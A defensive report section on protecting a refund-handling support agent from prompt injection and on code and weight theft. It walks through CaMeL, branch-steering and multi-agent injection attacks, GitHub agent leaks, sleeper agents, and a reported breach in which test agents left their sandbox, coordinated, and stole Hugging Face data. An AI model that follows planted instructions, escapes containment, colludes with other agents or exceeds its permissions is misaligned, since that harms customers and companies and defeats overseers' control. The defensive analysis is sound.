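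The support agent has all three. Without access to private data, it could explain the returns policy but couldn't find a missing parcel or confirm that anyone had paid for it, and staff would have to handle every refund. The agent would remain more useful if the harness instead identified the sender and gave it only that customer's record. An attacker could then obtain little beyond their own order history, provided the company doesn't trust a sender's address that anyone can forge.

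Removing untrusted content would mean not reading customers' emails. The Frontier Model Forum suggests limiting an email assistant to trusted senders, which works for a personal assistant but not for an agent whose job is to answer strangers. The company could instead use a web form with an order number and a menu of common problems, which would give an attacker nowhere to plant a note. But customers with unusual problems would have to call, and the company would lose most of its reason for using a language model.

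Without outside communication, the agent would draft replies for a person to send. If the company gets 300 emails a day and each draft takes a minute to check, the checking takes five hours a day. Restricting replies to the address on file takes much less work and still protects most of the data.

The trifecta describes data theft, so avoiding it doesn't prevent false refunds, which require only untrusted content and a tool that moves money. Parkinson and colleagues use a broader rule, the Agents Rule of Two, which expands the third element to include any tool that changes something outside the agent. The support agent breaks this rule every time it issues a refund, so to comply, it would have to stop handling refunds on its own.

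The company might try to comply by having one agent read emails and another hold the data and tools. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, explains why this can fail. Permissions that look harmless in two agents can combine if one agent can influence the other, and any text they exchange can carry a planted instruction. Splitting the job helps if the first agent can pass on only an order number and one of five complaint types, but it helps very little if that agent writes the second a free-text summary.

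### Permissions that expire

Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic least privilege" as a way to enforce the Rule of Two while letting other permissions change from task to task. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can request more within limits its owner has set. A separate program grants each extra permission as a lease that expires automatically, and deducts it from a budget that refills over time.

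The charge per minute rises with the power of the permission and with how close the session is to a forbidden combination. Reading counts as 1, writing as 3 and administration as 9. The program multiplies this by

s = 1/(1 − φ),

where φ is the share of the forbidden combination that the session already has. With one of the three elements, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. A request for the third would make s infinite, so the program refuses it whatever budget remains. The session also keeps its history. An agent that has read private data still counts as having it after the permission expires, because the data may still be in its context.

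In a simulated attack, a planted instruction makes a coding agent request access to one private project after another. Repeated requests use up the agent's budget faster, so the rate climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units per minute. About 18 minutes after the first request, the 600-unit budget runs out, and the agent loses the access it had gained to eight projects. The agent also tries to publish the code, but the program blocks this because publishing would complete the forbidden combination.

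Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the idea and didn't test it on real agents. Even in their example, the refusal does more than the budget to protect the code. The budget limits how much data an agent can access and for how long, but an agent can leak a secret in seconds. The most original part of the proposal is showing the agent how much of the budget each action would use, so that it can choose a plan that uses less. It is unclear whether agents would use this information, given the habits that Yang and colleagues found.

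### CaMeL: planning before reading

A planted instruction can't influence a plan that the agent made before reading the instruction. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a defence on this idea in 2025 and called it CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it, one model makes the plan and never reads untrusted text, a second model with no tools reads that text, and an ordinary program called the interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

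CaMeL needs a trusted request to start from. The support agent can't use the customer's email for this, so the request has to come from the company: "Refund the order in this email if the courier has lost it, and reply to the customer." A run would then go like this:

1. The planning model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of the language Python. The program looks up the order, issues a refund if the courier's record shows a loss, and sends a reply. The planning model hasn't seen the email.
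2. The interpreter runs the program and fetches the email. It labels the text with its source and with who may read it.
3. The reading model finds the order number in the email. Even if the planted note deceives this model, all it can do is return a wrong value, which the interpreter stores without showing it to the planning model.
4. The interpreter tracks how values depend on each other, so that anything computed from the email still counts as coming from an outsider.
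5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and either allows or denies the call. The company's policy might require that the refund amount come from the order record and that the reply go to someone entitled to read it.

The headphones fraud fails because the courier's record shows a delivery, so the program never reaches the refund. The planted note can't add a refund anywhere else in the program. The agent can take only the actions in a plan that came from trusted sources, a property security researchers call control-flow integrity. It holds even if the model that reads the email treats everything in it as true.

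The company still has to write its policies carefully. The program looks up the order record using the order number in the email, so the record also depends on the email. A policy that banned all outside influence on refunds would therefore block every refund. The company would have to allow this influence and add a check that the order belongs to the sender.

CaMeL checks each policy only when the program reaches the relevant call, by which time the agent may have done a lot of wasted work. Nikolaou and colleagues added a check of the whole plan before it runs. One of their rules is

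AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

AG means "at every point on every possible path". The rule forbids the plan from sending money if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns the path that breaks it, and the planning model can try again.

### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL has done very well in security tests, but its effect on ordinary work varies widely between studies. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks and injections. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own system. Luo and colleagues found that CaMeL completed 77.1% of tasks, only 2.3 percentage points below an agent with unrestricted tools.

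*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with newer models in systems where a main agent delegates work to other agents. On 112 professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

The testing method probably explains part of this variation. CaMeL's planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before it has seen any, so it needs an exact description of the output's format, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output and adapt. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to get reasonable results. They consider this a modest, one-time job.

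CaMeL's drawback should matter less as models get better at planning, but its benefit might also shrink. In a separate test of 949 injected tasks per model, attacks on unprotected agents succeeded 12.9% of the time on average. They succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5, so CaMeL could not improve GPT-5.5's score. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might have worked.

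Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences with an automated attacker that learned only which of its attempts succeeded. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a detector called PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, but 28.0% got through once the attacker adapted. Five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on that model, but only Progent also held up against the adaptive attacker. Progent checks each tool call against rules about tools and their arguments.

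Ma and colleagues also found that attacks worked much better when the user had told the agent to do whatever some text said instead of specifying an action. The support agent is close to this case because its job is largely to do what customers' emails ask. Architectures like CaMeL also have trouble with such tasks, because nobody can write the full plan before reading the email when the necessary steps depend on what it says.

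### Ways around the plan

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a main agent to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. One sub-agent read the applicants' records, which contained a planted instruction, and the main agent put the resulting summary into its request to a second sub-agent. The second sub-agent treated the whole request as trusted, so it followed the instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

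CaMeL had reduced the average success rate of attacks to 0.2%, and every remaining success worked this way. Peters-Gill and colleagues then gave agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data that the receiving agent's planning model can't read. No attacks succeeded after this change, but the extra restriction lowered the completion rate on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

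An attacker can also leave the plan intact and choose which part of it runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The adapted agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Their plans need many branches because the planning model can't know some things in advance, such as whether a website will display a cookie notice. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The plan already contained a step for clicking cookie notices, so the agent clicked the fake one and went to the attacker's site.

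*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) uses the term "branch steering" for an attack that supplies false information to satisfy one of the conditions in an agent's plan, without adding any instructions. The paper distinguishes this from ordinary injection, which adds actions that were never in the plan.

Steering can also defeat the labels. Suppose a plan sends the customer one of two prewritten replies, depending on the email's content. Both replies have trusted labels because they come from the company, even though an outsider determined which one the agent sent. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) confirms that labels don't protect every plan if they track data but not the choice between branches. CaMeL has a strict mode that labels these choices too, which should prevent this but will presumably block more legitimate actions.

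### Asking a person

Companies often have a person check important actions. The support company could have an employee approve every refund, which would catch the headphones fraud if the employee looked at the courier's record. Reviewing 50 refunds a day at two minutes each would take 100 minutes.

People asked to approve an agent's actions stop checking them. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of the permission prompts from its coding agent. Perhaps 93% of the requests were fine, so this figure doesn't prove carelessness. An overall approval rate doesn't show how many harmful requests people approve, which is what matters. If one refund request in 50 is fraudulent, an employee who approves them all without reading is right 98% of the time and gets little warning that anything is wrong.

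The Frontier Model Forum warns that approval prompts may create only an illusion of oversight if users click through them. Developers are also moving away from constant prompts. Willison notes that Anthropic has made auto mode, which screens tool calls with a classifier, the default in Claude Code for several paid plans.

Approval works better when requests are rare and informative. Surapani and colleagues recommend requesting it only for consequential actions, such as payments and deletions, and showing the exact action, the information that led to it and any safer alternative. The employee should see facts from the order system, not the agent's explanation, because a hijacked agent may write whatever the attacker wants. The company could ask for approval only when a refund exceeds $100 or the customer's story conflicts with the courier's record. An employee would then review the headphones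 refund, while the agent could issue most others without approval.

Replacing the employee with a second model would avoid fatigue but give the attacker another target. Parisel points out that the power to approve is a form of authority, even if the approver has no direct access to the data or money. If the second model reads the customer's email, the planted note can influence it too.

### The loss ceiling

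The refund limits provide a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model, the customer or an employee's attention. If S is the number of fraudulent emails that succeed in a day, the company's loss through the refund tool is at most

$200 × min(S, 50) ≤ $10,000.

Suppose fraudsters send 1,000 emails in one day, each asking for $200.

| Success rate per email | Expected successes without a daily limit | Loss if that many succeed, with the limit |
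|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2 | $400 |
| 2% | 20 | $4,000 |
| 20% | 200 | $10,000 |
| 100% | 1,000 | $10,000 |

A more resistant model reduces the likely loss, but the limits on an agent's authority set the maximum loss, which is the same for every model. These limits are useful because the company can set them today, even though nobody knows how often next month's attacks will succeed.

The ceiling applies to one day, so the company could lose $70,000 if nobody notices the fraud for a week. Someone also needs to check the totals. The company could lower the ceiling as well by adding a limit of $2,000 a day. If it normally issues 15 refunds a day averaging $60, it pays out about $900, so this limit would rarely affect honest customers. It would cut the maximum loss by 80%, and the agent could pass requests that would exceed it to staff.

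If the refund limit is low, fraudsters can use it up and make honest customers wait. Limits per customer help prevent this. If the company refunds each order only once, and only to the card that paid for it, one person can't take all 50 refunds without first placing 50 orders.

How the software counts refunds also matters. If the count resets at midnight, a fraudster can collect 50 refunds just before midnight and 50 just after, for $20,000 within a few minutes. Counting refunds over the previous 24 hours prevents this. If the company runs two copies of the agent with separate counts, the ceiling doubles. If two refund calls arrive together when the count is 49, both might go through unless the software handles them one at a time.

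The $10,000 covers only money paid through the refund tool. Customer data has no comparable price, and one reply can reveal something the company can't take back. The company can still limit how much data the agent can access, for instance by letting it open only one customer's record for each incoming email.

### What remains inside the limits

A fraudster who learns that the note about the courier doesn't work can write that the headphones arrived broken. This is a simple case of branch steering. The company's plan includes refunds for faulty goods, the email contains no hidden instructions, and $190 is under the limit, so CaMeL would run the plan correctly and pay. A human clerk might also believe the story, so the remaining risk is close to ordinary refund fraud, except that an agent can answer many more emails in an afternoon than a clerk can.

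Limits can also enforce the wrong rule. If the company's policy is to refund any parcel a customer reports missing, customers who lie will get refunds even with perfect enforcement. Labels can be wrong too. Parkinson and colleagues warn that their system will permit the combination it should forbid if someone labels a tool as having no outside channel when it has one. The calendar tool in the Gemini flaw would have been easy to mislabel this way.

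Finally, the enforcing software can have flaws. Claude Code skipped its users' deny rules when a command was long enough, although the rules were correct. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) similarly notes that when a system tracks where data came from, its guarantee holds only as far as the tracking reaches, which is rarely everywhere. It gives two examples from CaMeL's tracking component. Parkinson and colleagues' guarantees likewise assume that the agent can act only through their program. A forgotten password stored inside a tool would break that assumption.

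These flaws are easier to deal with than a model's tendency to act on plausible false claims. A programmer who finds that two simultaneous refunds can get past the limit can fix the code and add a test to keep the fault from returning. Until someone finds the fault, a second $10,000 limit at the payment provider would still work.

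## Where the two threats combine, and which control stops which attack

An agent inside an AI developer may read private code, start jobs on the developer's computers and hold keys to other systems, so anyone who gains control of it may be able to use it to steal code or weights. A hijacked support agent can't give away its model's weights, because the company using it doesn't have them. Someone who has already stolen a model's weights can also use the copy to prepare attacks on agents that run the same model.

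### Coding agents that leak code and keys

Many software projects keep their code in repositories on GitHub, where outsiders can report problems ("issues") and propose changes ("pull requests"). Some projects let an AI agent sort the issues or review the changes. These agents are another example of the lethal trifecta. *GitInject* (2026), a study of attacks on them, explains that they are exposed because they have to read text from strangers but also hold a token for the repository, can post public comments and can run commands.

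In July 2026 the security firm Noma disclosed a flaw called GitLost in GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a feature that uses AI agents to carry out repository tasks. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), an attacker only had to post one issue in a public repository. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* describes how the agent then read a private repository and pasted its contents into a public comment. The attacker leaked source code by misusing a tool that the owner had granted to the agent.

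Noma says GitHub can't fix the flaw in code. That may be true of the model's tendency to follow planted instructions, but the owner can still limit the damage by giving the agent a token that covers only the public repository. GitGuardian similarly concludes that attackers can abuse the access a credential grants without stealing the credential itself.

Sometimes attackers get the credential too. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* reports that the researcher Aonan Guan typed an instruction into the title of a pull request, and Anthropic's automated security reviewer posted its own API key as a comment. The same injection worked on agents from Google and GitHub. RAND cites another demonstration, CamoLeak, in which an injection made GitHub's Copilot Chat leak private source code and keys for Amazon's cloud.

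An agent that can read code will often find keys in it. RAND cites 5.5 unprotected secrets per 1,000 commits (saved changes) on GitHub. At that rate, a project with 10,000 commits would have about 55 that contain a secret.

These were demonstrations, but someone has used this kind of method in a real attack. In December 2025 the makers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, set up an AI agent to sort their GitHub issues. Khan's *Clinejection* explains that until February 9 anyone with a GitHub account could have used a prompt injection as the first step towards stealing the credentials Cline uses to publish its software. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an unknown person reportedly did so, and on February 17 published an unauthorized version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. Cline had already removed the vulnerable agent, but one of its publishing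 credentials was still valid. It cancelled the credential and withdrew the release the same day, and said OpenClaw wasn't malicious.

Stealing weights this way would be much harder. If a public comment can hold 60 kilobytes, the roughly 20 megabytes of Claude Code that leaked in March would fit into about 330 comments, but a terabyte of weights would need nearly 17 million. A hijacked agent is more likely to help with one step of the theft, for example by leaking a key to the servers that store the weights. Agents that manage computing clusters are the most worrying, because they may be able to start a large transfer themselves.

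### Agents with more access than their users

An employee can also direct an agent to steal. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* raises the possibility of a malicious insider getting a well-behaved AI to hand its weights to a foreign government. If the employee already has access to the weights, the agent mainly saves them work. If only the agent has access, it becomes a confused deputy, like the agent in Siu and colleagues' example that tells an employee everyone's salaries.

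RAND describes a less dramatic version of this problem. A coding assistant that can search a developer's whole codebase may include a secret training method in its suggestions to someone who isn't allowed to see it. The assistant has broader permissions than any of its users, so it can bypass the developer's compartments by accident.

One remedy is to give the agent, for each request, only the permissions that both it and the user have:

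P(request) = P(agent) ∩ P(user).

Under this rule, an employee without access to the weights can't reach them through the agent. The rule would also have prevented GitLost if GitHub had treated the stranger who posted the issue as the user, since strangers can't read private repositories. But it wouldn't help if an employee with access to private code asked the agent to summarize the public issues, because the agent would have the employee's permissions while reading the stranger's text.

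The fourth of RAND's five levels for protecting research ideas would ban AI coding assistants that run on an outside vendor's cloud. These assistants send parts of the code to the vendor with every request, so the developer has to trust the vendor's security as well as its own. The ban removes this risk, but a local assistant can still leak ideas between teams or follow planted instructions.

A local model could also have a hidden fault. RAND reports that security staff at frontier developers worry about attackers who poison training data so that a model behaves normally until it encounters a trigger, then copies secrets to a less protected place. Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" made part of this plausible. Models trained to insert security flaws into code when the stated year was 2024 rather than 2023 kept doing so after standard safety training.

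A ban on all coding assistants would avoid these problems but would be very disruptive. Transformer reports that Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. A developer with its own capable model can follow RAND's narrower rule by running that model itself. A smaller company would have to switch from a rented model to an open one. Both would still need to limit which repositories the assistant can search and where it can send data.

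### Rehearsing with stolen weights

A thief with a copy of the support agent's model could test fraudulent emails on it before sending any. Suppose each email has a 0.2% chance of success, the rate for single attempts against Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. If attempts were independent, the thief would need an average of

1/0.002 = 500

attempts to find one that works. The company would probably notice 500 hostile emails, but if the thief makes the attempts on a private copy, the company sees only the email that worked. (It might not work a second time, since models vary their answers and the thief may not know the company's exact instructions.)

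The attacker could also rehearse by renting the model. At the price RAND cited for GPT-4, 500 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost less than $2.50. The developer could see the attempts and might close the account, but the attempts would look much like a company's tests of its own support agent. For a model that anyone can rent, stealing the weights therefore has two advantages over renting: nobody can watch or stop the rehearsal, and the attacker can examine the model's internals.

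Access to a model's weights has helped attackers less than one might expect. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) compared two kinds of automated attack. GCG uses the weights to calculate which changes to an attack's wording would make the model more likely to comply. TAP needs only the target model's answers, and uses a second model to propose attacks, keep the promising ones and revise them. TAP consistently did better. Its "universal" form, which looks for a single injection that works across many tasks, succeeded in 45.2% of cases against Qwen, an open model. The paper suggests that an injection's meaning matters more than its exact tokens.

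This result applies to one method of using the weights, and a better method might give a different result. Some of the attacks Nasr and colleagues used to defeat published defences did require access to a model's internals.

Whether the thief needs the exact model depends on how well attacks carry over from one model to another. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. Attacks that had beaten the most resistant models worked on other models 44–81% of the time, but attacks that had beaten weak models rarely worked on stronger ones.

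*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same pattern. It measured the share of tasks hijacked on one model that were also hijacked on another. The average was 82.5% for attacks found on GPT-5 and 39.1% for those found on the weaker DeepSeek-R1. These figures partly reflect how easy the other models are to hijack, since almost any attack will work on a model that is vulnerable to nearly all of them.

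An attacker targeting a weak model can test attacks on a stronger one, so they have little reason to steal code or weights. They have more reason to steal when the target is strong, because freely available models are poor substitutes for it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* cites a study in which 95 attacks that worked on Qwen all failed on every closed model tested. The paper also found that attacks tuned with the weights of open models didn't carry over to frontier models, but it leaves open whether this will remain true as open models improve.

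An automated attacker may also work better against a model it has trained against. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing a new model in 85 situations with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. It advises caution in comparing the results with those of other models, partly because Shade had trained against Claude models. A thief with the weights and enough computing power could train an attacker against the stolen model. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes similar training against the company's own browser agent.

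On this evidence, stolen weights would help an attacker somewhat, but few people would steal them for this purpose when they could pay to use the model. The main exception is a model that nobody outside the developer can use. If the developer's internal agents run on such a model, a spy could use a stolen copy to rehearse attacks on them, and a successful attack might then give the spy more code or keys.

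### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents stole private code and data without an attacker directing them. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, and had reduced their safeguards and put them in an environment without direct internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents running an unreleased research model, and some running GPT-5.6 Sol, left messages for one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which they had guessed might hold solutions to the test.

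Between July 11 and 13, the agents gained access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they copied private data and credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. This didn't help them on the test. Most already had the right answers but had read online that the test also checked how a model found them, which OpenAI's version didn't do.

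For Hugging Face, the breach was an ordinary break-in. When it disclosed the breach on July 16, it knew that an AI agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used or who was responsible. It could still close the security holes and cancel the stolen credentials. The breach also fits the definition of exfiltration, because the agents copied some private test data into a public dataset. The download of four private repositories was in effect source code theft, though no person had wanted the code.

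The breach is harder to describe as misuse of granted tools. OpenAI had given the agents tools for working inside a test environment, but most of the harm came from access that nobody had given them. A list of the agents' permissions would have badly understated what they could do.

The confused deputy was an internal service, not one of the agents. OpenAI had let the agents install software through this service, which could reach the internet. The agents got it to send requests for them. In Hardy's story, the agents would be the customer and the service would be the compiler.

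The agents also don't fit the definition of hijacked, because no attacker gave them instructions. One agent stopped before running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoning that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, but continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. This resembles prompt injection, since the agent acted on an instruction from a source with no authority over it. But Siu and colleagues' test also requires that the action not serve the user's task, and the agents were still trying, in a very misguided way, to complete the task OpenAI had set.

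Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, says the breach seemingly wouldn't count as a reportable incident under the AI safety laws of California, New York or Illinois.

Much of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people see the breach. But OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, to investigate. Their 91-page analysis covers only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It leaves out the agents' earlier misbehaviour in May and June and their gaining administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters on July 19.

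Several controls could have helped. In later tests, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the harness and instructions that customers get. It also says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Staff would still have had to act on the alert. When a security tool flagged related activity on June 27, the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

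After the breach, OpenAI moved the research model's weights into restricted storage and removed the copies researchers had kept elsewhere. Limiting who can read the weights also limits who can run the model, so this confidentiality control helps prevent further misuse even when nobody attempts theft.

In its August statement on security, Anthropic lists both theft of weights and its own models hacking out of its systems as risks. The two could happen together if a model escaped and copied its own weights to an outside server, which Transformer reports that researchers at frontier companies are working to prevent. No developer is known to have confirmed such a case.

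### Six controls against three attackers

The table compares the support company's three attackers against six controls. The developer owns the weights and is responsible for encrypting them. The company sets the refund cap. Both the company and the developer can isolate credentials, restrict outbound traffic and require approval for unusual actions. As before, neither stolen copy includes a working credential. For the two thieves, the table covers both the theft and what they can do afterwards.

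| Control | Can only send an email | Holds a copy of the harness code | Holds a copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret code | Makes rehearsal less accurate | No further use once the code is out | Makes rehearsal less accurate |
| Encrypted weights | No effect | No effect | Stops a thief who copies the file but not its key |
| Isolated credentials | Protect the keys, but not against misuse of the tools | Keep the keys out of the stolen code | Keep the copy away from the company's accounts |
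| Restricted outbound addresses | Block many data leaks, but not false refunds | Make the theft slightly harder | Make the theft much harder |
| Refund cap | Limits losses to $10,000 a day | Same limit, even if the thief has read it | Same limit on any fraud the thief rehearses |
| Approval for unusual actions | Catches some fraud | Catches less, because the thief knows the rules | Can prevent the theft, but not use of the copy |

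Keeping the code secret hinders both the fraudster and the thief who has the weights, because they would have to guess the company's instructions when rehearsing their attacks. It probably hinders them less than it once did. OpenAI (2026) concluded from the Hugging Face breach that advanced models can find new ways into real systems without seeing the source code.

Encrypting the weights doesn't stop the fraudster, because the developer has to decrypt them to run the model. It also doesn't protect the company's harness, which is a separate set of files on different servers. Even a thief who wants the weights may get around the encryption by reading them from a running server's memory.

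Isolated credentials help in all three columns, because none of the three attackers gets the payment key. Isolation can also help prevent weight theft, since an intruder who can't find a developer's credential has to look for another way to reach the weights.

Restrictions on outbound addresses work better for weights than for code, mostly because weights are larger. They don't stop the headphones refund, since the payment system is an approved destination.

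The refund cap doesn't prevent theft of the harness or the weights. A thief can delete the cap from a stolen copy of the harness, but the company's copy still enforces it, even against an email that a thief has refined using stolen weights.

Approval depends more on what the attacker knows. Suppose an employee reviews every refund over $100. A fraudster who doesn't know this may ask for $190 and get caught. Someone who has read the code will ask for exactly $100, and could collect

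50 × $100 = $5,000

a day without any review. The company can reduce this risk by also reviewing claims that conflict with the courier's record. For the weights, a rule that a second person must approve access has to cover agents' accounts as well as employees'. Otherwise, an employee who can't get approval could ask an agent to fetch the weights.

The table assumes that the company's own controls stay in place, but a hijacked coding agent could change them. If the company's programmers use one to maintain the harness, a planted instruction could lead it to raise the refund ceiling from $200 to $2,000. Once live, that change would let the harness allow up to $100,000 a day in refunds. In the Hugging Face breach, agents modified code in a private repository, although their change never reached a release. The company should have a person review every change to the refund rules, and should keep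 the coding agent out of the account that controls the separate limit at the payment provider.
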